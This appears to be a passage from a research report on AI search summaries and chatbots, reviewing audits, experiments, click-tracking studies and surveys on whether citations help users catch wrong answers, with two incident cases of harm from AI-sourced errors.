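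Answers also change from day to day, as the title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. It is the first report from a test of chatbots by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. When Xu and colleagues sent Google the same query on different days and got an Overview both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%. Some of this change is desirable because the news changes. But it means that although an audit can estimate how often a system's answers are supported, it can't show whether the answer a particular user sees is supported.

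### How splitting an answer can mislead

A claim that the model fails to extract is never checked. Two people compared 100 Overviews with the lists of claims that Grok had extracted from them. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the lists left out 273 facts, about one in six. In one published example, the Overview names ESPN, ABC, the NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as the channels showing the NFL draft, but the list leaves out ESPN. If the missing facts lack support as often as the extracted claims, the average Overview contains about 1.7 unsupported claims instead of 1.4.

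The researchers told the model to leave advice, opinions and general statements off its list of facts, because these are hard to mark as true or false. The list would include "Taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding" but not "Don't take them together." The high score for health therefore doesn't cover the sentences that a lay user is most likely to act on.

Extracted claims can also lose their context. The same football Overview puts the first round on Thursday and the other rounds "over the next two days". One of the extracted claims is that rounds two to seven will occur over the next two days, but someone who reads only that claim can't tell which days those are. Half of the 24 faulty claims had this kind of problem.

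An audit's result also depends on the size of the claims it splits an answer into. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that different checking models work best with claims of different sizes, and one did better with two facts at a time than with one. Splitting too far produces trivial claims. For example, "The String is a collection of poetry" becomes "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". Trivial claims are usually easy to support, so they lower the error rate without making the answer better. If one of an answer's five claims is unsupported, adding five supported trivial claims lowers its error rate from 20% to 10%.

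Even if trivial claims are excluded, a simple count gives every claim the same weight. A user might ask whether ibuprofen and aspirin are safe to take together. If the answer correctly states that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory, that aspirin is one too and that pharmacies sell both, but wrongly states that they are safe together, the count would show support for three of its four claims even though it gets the user's question wrong.

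A claim may also rest on an unstated assumption. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". Checking this by asking which Bollywood film won assumes that there were Oscars in 1928, but the first ceremony was in 1929. Their method checks whether there was an Oscar that year before checking whether a Bollywood film won it.

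Splitting claims into questions raised the accuracy of the checking models by up to about six points. Removing the hidden assumptions added little, changing accuracy by between −1.8 and +1.0 points compared with splitting alone in the main results. The questions also covered only 87% to 89% of the parts of each claim, so this method misses facts too.

Other problems belong to the answer as a whole. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that subtly made conspiracy theories seem legitimate. Such an answer could pass a check of every claim, and so could an answer that leaves out a warning, because the check covers only the claims in the answer.

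### From unsupported claims to mistaken beliefs

Audits measure text, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether errors in Overviews change what people believe. The 11% could overstate the harm, because some unsupported claims are true and readers may skip or doubt some of the false ones. It could also understate the harm, because the heart patient who reads an accurate, fully supported answer about headache tablets may wrongly conclude that the advice applies to them. A reader who sees only the Overview also cannot tell when a cited page contradicts it. How often this misleads people depends on whether they open the links and whether the presence of links makes them more willing to believe the answer.

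## Experiments on citations and trust in AI search

A link lets a reader check an AI search answer, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Researchers can study this by showing people the same text with and without links. If links mainly reassure readers, readers will trust the text more when it has links, whether or not the links work.

### The same answers with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. They first sent Google 11,372 real search queries from each of seven countries, and Google returned an AI Overview for 51% of those about health. For the experiment, they used Google's AI text for nine searches. Five were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs lost to AI, vaccines for adults and climate change.

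In the spring of 2024, 4,927 US adults, a nationally representative sample, each read all nine answers. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was. The trust score was the average of these five ratings. They also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend.

Li and Aral randomly assigned people to six groups of about 800 each. One group saw the plain text, labelled as AI-generated. Another saw the same text in the layout of an ordinary Google excerpt and was told that AI had not created it. The other four groups saw the AI text with one addition each: clickable references, coloured highlighting, the percentage of users who had found the answer helpful, or Google's description of how the system works. Three of these additions came in two versions, and each person in those groups saw both.

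| Change | Compared with | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-search label | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| References | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| User feedback, good or bad | Plain AI answer | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Description of the system | Plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| One invalid reference | Only valid references | −0.02 | −0.01 |
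| Orange highlighting only | Orange and green | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Negative feedback | Positive feedback | −0.21 | −0.29 |

References raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. In their main analysis, Li and Aral treated each person's nine ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. They also ran a stricter test, reshuffling people between the groups 500 times to see what chance alone would produce. In that test, the effect of references on trust was significant (p = 0.030), but the effect of the ordinary-search label was not (p = 0.27). The paper's headline claim that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is therefore doubtful, although people do seem less willing to share AI answers.

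To test invalid references, Li and Aral replaced one link in seven of the answers, using a broken link in five and a link to an irrelevant page in two. Each person in the references group saw three of the seven answers with a bad link, and this made no significant difference to their trust. But a reader has to click a broken link to find out that it is broken. People with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer than people without them and made only a third of a click more, so most of them probably never found the bad link. The result therefore doesn't show whether people trust an answer after finding a bad link, or what happens when every link in an answer is invented.

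One of Google's own answers contained a serious mistake. Its suggestions for fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Inflation was still one of only three topics on which people trusted the answer significantly more with references than without them, even though the cited article could have alerted them to the mistake.

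References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among those with one. The description of the system had no effect on average, but it made people without a degree more willing to share the answers and raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The description listed the system's weaknesses but also said that the system could "significantly mitigate" invented facts. People with degrees trusted the AI text more to begin with. These results suggest that the people least able to judge an answer may be the most easily reassured, although education isn't the same as knowledge of a subject.

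User feedback affected trust more than references did. Li and Aral showed people the percentage of users who had supposedly found an answer helpful. People trusted an answer less when this figure was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%, even though the percentages were chosen at random and contained no information about the answers.

### Highlighting doubtful statements

In the highlighting group, green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Li and Aral added the colours by hand and used orange for claims with conflicting evidence online.

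The experiment doesn't establish their claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low, because nobody saw green alone. People saw either orange alone or both colours, and the table gives the average effect of the two versions (−0.16) and the difference between them (0.34). If people saw each version about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 and the two colours together hardly changed it, so green may have offset the effect of orange.

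Highlighting that lowers trust in a survey may still be useful when an answer contains an error, because people should trust doubtful claims less. Testing this requires answers known to be wrong. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues used such answers in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), where people researched and compared products with either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. People with the AI tool finished faster and decided about as accurately when its information was reliable, but they relied too much on it when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting of possible errors helped people spot wrong information substantially more often, and their decisions improved.

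### Random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ten questions of their own, whereas participants in Li and Aral's experiment read answers to questions they had not asked. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. For some participants, a program then searched Google for the text of the answer and attached one or five of the results as citations. For others, it attached unrelated links from earlier participants' questions. A third group saw no citations.

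On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their trust in the answers at 7.73 on average without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with relevant ones, but according to the abstract, even random citations raised trust. By a rough calculation, the increase was between 0.1 and 0.3 points, which could be due to chance with about 100 people in each group.

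The 0.27-point gap between random and relevant citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and people saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the other 90%, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one. For the checked answers alone to cause the gap, their ratings would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. People who had found a random link also didn't trust later answers less. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to chance differences between the groups.

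The more reliable finding is that having citations at all raised trust, as it did in Li and Aral's experiment. A random citation looks the same as a relevant one to someone who doesn't look at the link's address.

### Why people who check report less trust

Ding and colleagues also found that people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have reduced trust, for example because people found bad links. But the researchers did not decide who checked, so it may instead be that people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check its citations.

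Suppose people doubt one answer in ten, and rate the doubted answers 6.5 and the rest 8.3. If they check only the answers they doubt, the checked answers will score 1.8 points lower even if nobody learns anything from checking. Ding and colleagues expected something like this, starting from the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unsupervised.

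Checkers also differed from other participants in ways unrelated to the answers. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often. Of the people who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to touch one of five numbers than a single number.

To measure the effect of checking citations, researchers would have to ask a random half of the participants to open the links, then compare their judgements with those of the other half. They would also have to define checking as more than glancing at a link's address, because an address can show that a citation is irrelevant but not whether the page supports the answer.

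### When links help and when they only reassure

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, in which sources made people accept fewer wrong answers, but the three experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Questions | Links | Measure | Effect of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Factual, with a known answer | Real and relevant | Answers accepted | More right answers and fewer wrong ones accepted |
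| Li and Aral | Mostly policy debates | Google's own, with some replaced | Rated trust | Slightly higher trust, even with a bad link |
| Ding and colleagues | Participants' own | Relevant or random | Rated trust | Higher trust |

Different measures could explain much of the conflict, because average trust can rise while people accept fewer wrong answers. If 95% of the answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment had been right, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the rates they actually did, sources would have raised average acceptance from 68% to 73%. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that sources had made people more trusting, and would miss that they had also helped people reject errors.

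How much a citation helps also depends on the question. A reader can open one page to check whether the lungs or the skin contain more water, but no single page settles whether gun control reduces crime. On questions like the second, a reader can learn little from a link except that a source exists.

The quality of the links also differed, and only Kim and colleagues used real, relevant links throughout. The most likely explanation for all three results is that links slightly reassure most readers and help the few who use them, when the linked page contains the answer.

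### Showing the supporting passage

When an answer links to a long page, the reader has to find the passage that supports it. A system could instead show that passage. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people in the United States. Each person judged 15 answers about three articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what threatened the species, and on average 30% of them were wrong.

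One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. A third group saw an explanation from a language model asked to justify the answer.

Irons and colleagues report how many answers people judged correctly and how many they accepted. The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from these two figures:

share of wrong answers accepted = 0.5 − (share judged correctly − share accepted) ÷ 0.6

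With the three paragraphs, people judged 83.1% of answers correctly and accepted 64.7%, so they accepted about 19% of the wrong ones.

| Support | Time per answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted (calculated) | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

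The differences in overall accuracy were not significant, but people with the explanation caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups. They also trusted the AI system more. This may be partly because the instructions described the explanation as a check by a different AI, which would decide whether the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

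With the paragraphs, people took less time than with the full article and didn't accept more errors. But they rejected more right answers, probably because three paragraphs didn't always contain everything needed to confirm a list or summary. As with Kim and colleagues' sources, these rejections would matter more with a more accurate system. If the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge more answers correctly with the explanation than with the paragraphs once the system was right more than about 74% of the time.

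The experiment shows only how passages affect people who read them, because Irons and colleagues excluded participants who mostly ignored the supporting material. The articles were also written for the general public, so a passage from a medical journal might help a lay reader much less.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights that linked facts in a question to the steps of a model's reasoning. The highlights cut the time 63 students took to check an answer by about 15 seconds, or roughly a quarter, but also made them more inclined to accept it.

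A system also has to find the right passage, which is harder than finding the right document. In one test in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), a model scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 6 for picking out the right passages. A different method raised the passage score to 24 but lowered the document score to 49. If a product displayed the wrong passage, readers would have one more thing to check.

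### Making sources more visible

Companies could also show a short extract from each source beside the answer. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people use an AI search assistant to write a short essay on a policy question. Some saw no sources, and the others saw them in one of four layouts. People moved the mouse over sources about 25 times on average when the title and an extract were always visible, below the answer or in a sidebar, and about four or five times when the details were hidden until they clicked or hovered. But people clicked on a source less than once per session on average in every layout.

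In a second experiment, reported in He and Liu (2026), *Seeing to Think?*, 372 people used the same four layouts. They had more reason to look at the sources because they had to cite at least four. The median session lasted 23 minutes, but people spent an average of only 23 to 69 seconds reading the sources they opened. The layout made no significant difference to how much they trusted the assistant.

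A language model scored the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored higher than those written with the hidden list when the assistant gave many citations, and lower when it gave few. On the published figures, the scores were about equal at roughly 20 citations. People saw about 26 on average, so the sidebar's advantage in a typical session was small. Essay scores also don't measure whether people believed false claims.

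### AI search compared with ordinary search

People who learned about a topic from a language model's summary came away with shallower knowledge than people who used web links, even when the core facts were the same. The finding comes from seven experiments by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun with 10,462 participants, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes a test in which 1,501 people rated advice that participants had written afterwards. The raters didn't know how the writers had done their research, but they found advice based on AI search less informative and less trustworthy.

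Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with about 800 people testing a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. The links did not change the results, and only about one in four clicked on any link. The researchers measured depth of knowledge partly by asking people what they had learned and partly by analysing what they wrote, so the results don't show that AI users believed more false things. Someone who only needs to know whether to take two tablets may not need deep knowledge, but someone who has to explain a decision or adapt the advice to their circumstances may miss what they would have picked up from reading several pages.

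In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, the odds of naming serious conditions that need urgent attention were about 1.6 times as high for people who used their usual methods, mostly internet search, as for chatbot users.

In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people to find live events in a catalogue of several thousand, using filters, an AI chat or both. The chat could draw only on the catalogue, so people couldn't go wrong by believing an invented fact. People with only the chat still did worst, and this held for three models, including GPT-5.4. The problem mainly affected people browsing without a particular artist, venue or team in mind. They often searched too narrowly and asked for kinds of events that the catalogue didn't contain, whereas filters show people which options exist. Lay users with a medical or legal question may have the same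 difficulty, because they don't know which possibilities to ask about.

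## Clicks, interviews, surveys and incidents: how people use AI search

People in an experiment know they should judge the answers they see, but at home they look something up and stop when they think they know it. Researchers have studied this everyday behaviour with browser software, interviews and surveys. A few wrong answers have led to hospital stays or court cases.

### Two weeks without AI Overviews

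A field experiment randomly changes something in people's ordinary lives and records what they do. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports one on Google Search. In January 2026, the researchers recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. All of them mainly used Google and Chrome, and they installed a desktop browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

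The extension changed nothing for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they probably didn't adjust their behaviour to suit the researchers.

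Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The extension also logged the Overviews it removed, which let Agarwal and Sen compare similar searches with and without one.

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced an Overview | Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
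| No Overview | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No Overview | Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

The first two rows show that Overviews reduced clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by 33%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen revised these figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. Out of 100 searches with an Overview, about 54 would have ended without a visit to another website anyway, 18 more did so because of the Overview, and 28 still led to a visit. The click counts exclude advertisements but include the Overview's own links, so people opening cited sources instead of ordinary results does not explain the drop.

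Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews further down made no difference to clicks. But Google doesn't choose the position at random, and it may place Overviews lower when people are looking for a particular website.

Over the two weeks, people with hidden Overviews visited about eight more websites from this kind of search than the other group, which visited about 16. Both groups made about the same number of searches and rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors away from publishers without measurably improving people's experience.

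Google disagrees, saying in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites are about the same as a year earlier and that users are happier. Total clicks could stay stable while clicks per search fell if people searched more, but Agarwal and Sen saw no increase in searching over the two weeks they studied. They also found no difference in how long people stayed on the websites they opened.

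Neither side measured whether people ended up with the right answer, and someone who believes a wrong Overview may be just as satisfied as someone who reads a correct page. The extra clicks when the Overview was hidden may not have been checks, since people often had to open a page to get any answer. The experiment therefore shows that Overviews replace some reading, but not how much checking they replace.

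People who are comfortable with AI tools seem to accept an Overview in place of a web page more often than others do. Before the experiment, participants rated how comfortable they were using AI tools to find information. When Overviews were visible, people who gave a rating of at least 4 out of 5 clicked 0.14 fewer times per search than the others. When Overviews were hidden, the gap was only 0.01, so these people don't seem to click less in general. The pattern was similar for people who trusted AI-generated information, but that difference could be due to chance. Overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37 than among younger people.

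### A week in AI Mode

In a second field experiment with 1,100 people, Wang, Gleason and colleagues randomly assigned some to a version of Google without AI features and others to AI Mode only. Lazuk (2026) summarises the results in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User*, and Dobler (2026) adds in *Studie* that the AI Mode group used it for one week.

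Removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, close to the 10 points Agarwal and Sen found across all searches, including those without an Overview. AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points, compared with 10 points in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The AI Mode figures are harder to compare because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which gave people more chances to click. Many of their participants also uninstalled the extension or found a way around it when it sent them to AI Mode.

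People using AI Mode opened fewer websites even though they reported less trust in the information they found on Google. They were also less satisfied and felt less in control, and some complained that they saw fewer sources or couldn't easily reach a particular website. Fewer clicks therefore don't necessarily mean that people trust the information more.

Some of the missing clicks may have gone to competing search engines, such as Bing or DuckDuckGo, since the share of people who used one rose by 11.2 points. People who choose AI Mode for a particular question may also like it better than people who have to use it for everything.

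### How often people open a cited source

The best-known figure on how often people click cited sources comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) examined the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults who had agreed to let Pew monitor their devices. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to these pages.

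Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often on pages with an Overview (26%, compared with 16%). These differences remained when the researchers allowed for the wording and length of the search and for each person's habits. But the searches could still have differed in other ways, and Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that Overviews caused the differences. The field experiments provide better evidence about whether they did.

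The 1% figure is probably too low. The browsing records contained the addresses of the results pages but not their contents, so the researchers loaded the pages again on 10 and 11 April to see which had Overviews. They counted a click only if it led to one of the first three sources in the April version. When Xu and colleagues repeated searches on different days, the Overviews almost never cited an identical set of pages. A source that someone opened in early March may therefore have gone by April, in which case the click was not counted.

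Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside Overviews attracted about 8% of all clicks. That works out to about three clicks on cited sources per 100 Overviews if "all clicks" means clicks from pages with an Overview, or closer to ten if it means clicks from all searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior by sharply reducing clicks* describes a usability study in which the figure was 7.4% on desktop and many participants treated the Overview as a complete answer.

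*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports that people visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the difference per question may be larger. But many people use ChatGPT to write emails or fix code, where there is no source to open.

| Evidence | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
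| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Clicks on cited sources per 100 Overviews (calculated) | 3 to 10 |
| The Decoder | Clicks on links in Overviews, desktop | 7.4% |
| *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* | ChatGPT sessions with a visit to an outside website | 5.4% |

All of these rates are well below that in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people opened a link in about a quarter of cases. People probably check more when they know someone is testing their answers. Page design also matters. Chapekis and colleagues point out that a phone may not display any of an Overview's sources until the user taps "Show more".

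Website owners see the same change as a loss of visitors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with versions in other languages, whose readers were presumably unaffected when Google introduced Overviews in the United States. Its October 2026 version estimates that Overviews reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia by about 5%. Xu and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of about 15% in their audit, so the estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Both figures include readers who never saw an Overview, so the effect on those who did is larger.

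### Why people leave links unopened

Search researchers call it "good abandonment" when people find what they need on the results page and leave without clicking. Someone who wants to know when a football match starts has no reason to open a website if the time is at the top of the page. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of the searches without an Overview also ended without a click.

A person who reads that two painkillers are safe together and then closes the browser may have trusted the answer too readily, wanted only a reminder after reading the packet, or doubted the answer and rung a pharmacist. The browsing record is the same in all three cases.

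Researchers could learn more from how often people open sources if they knew which Overviews were wrong. People who rarely open sources could still catch many errors if they did so more often below wrong Overviews, but would miss most errors if they did so equally often below right and wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim in 58% of Overviews. If people opened a source for 5% of Overviews regardless of quality, then in every 100 Overviews they would open one for about three of the 58 with an unsupported claim, and they might not open the page that revealed the problem.

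### Interviews with users of answer engines

Interviewers can ask people what they thought of an answer, which click records don't show. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues studied 21 people who used both ordinary search and "answer engines", their term for AI search products. The participants asked about subjects they knew well and about debated topics. The researchers identified 16 failings from the participants' comments, then evaluated You Chat, Bing Copilot and Perplexity.

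Participants found that some answers lacked detail or confidently presented only one side of a debate. Some citations did not support the sentence beside them, and some claims had no citation. Participants also found that verifying an answer took extra work, which fits the low click rates.

When people asked about their own fields, they could notice that an answer was too shallow or misrepresented a source. A lay user reading the same fluent paragraph with the same numbered links might never notice that it was shallow, and would have to open the source to find the misrepresentation.

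The interviews help identify what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does. The researchers asked 21 people to examine answers closely, and people who look for faults find more of them than people who just want an answer. The companies have also replaced the models behind these products since 2024.

### What people say about AI summaries

In a Pew survey from August 2026, 77% of US adults said they saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59% said they saw them often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025 (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may have become better at noticing them.

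Another 9% weren't sure how often they saw the summaries. The newsletter Plainspoke (2026) reports from the same survey that 76% of adults under 30 said they saw summaries often, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over. Older people may search less or ask different questions, but some may also read the summaries without recognising them as AI. If so, the survey would underestimate exposure most among the people least likely to know they should be careful.

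Of the people who had seen the summaries, 58% said they trusted the information at least somewhat, up from 53% in 2025. A quarter found the summaries extremely or very useful, 51% found them somewhat useful, and 24% found them not too useful or not useful at all. Most people therefore report moderate trust and benefit, which makes it unlikely that they leave links unopened because they believe everything they read.

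But "some" trust can mean different things. A person might believe summaries about football and ignore those about medicine, or believe nearly all of them but answer a pollster cautiously. In the experiments described earlier, people also followed advice from systems they rated as unreliable. The survey didn't ask people to judge any answers, so it can't show whether their trust was justified.

According to Plainspoke, Pew also found that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked*, found that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Plainspoke takes this as a sign that users don't simply accept what they read. That is partly right, but people can report only the errors they notice, so a user who believed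 every false statement would report none.

Many users seem to know this is a problem. In answer to another question, 29% of people who get news from chatbots said it was easy to tell what was true, 36% said it was difficult and 34% weren't sure.

Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*, found that 70% of US adults use a search engine for news at least occasionally, often to confirm a story or learn more about it. If the results begin with an AI summary, someone who searches to check a chatbot's answer may end up checking it against another language model, possibly one that drew on the same web page.

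### Two cases of acting on a wrong answer

Individual cases can show how checking failed, but not how often it fails, because they usually become public only after something has gone badly wrong. When someone checks an answer and avoids harm, the case usually goes unreported. In the two cases below, the wrong answers came from chatbots or similar AI tools rather than AI Overviews.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. Bromide is toxic in such amounts. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations and stayed for three weeks.

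The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish exactly what answer he got from ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been right for a question about chemistry but dangerous for one about food. If so, a link to a chemistry page could have supported the answer and made it more convincing without showing that bromide was unsafe to eat. A separate search for whether people can safely eat sodium bromide would have been far more useful, but he would have needed some reason to doubt the answer first.

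The second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, reached the High Court in London in June 2025. A man suing the bank had researched the law himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used the research in documents for the court. Of the 45 cases cited in those documents, 18 did not exist. Others were real but didn't contain the quoted words or didn't support the argument.

The failure here was in checking the sources. The client may not have been able to judge a legal argument, but finding out whether a case exists takes little legal knowledge and only a few minutes with a database. His solicitor had the knowledge and the duty to check, but relied on the client's research without verifying it.
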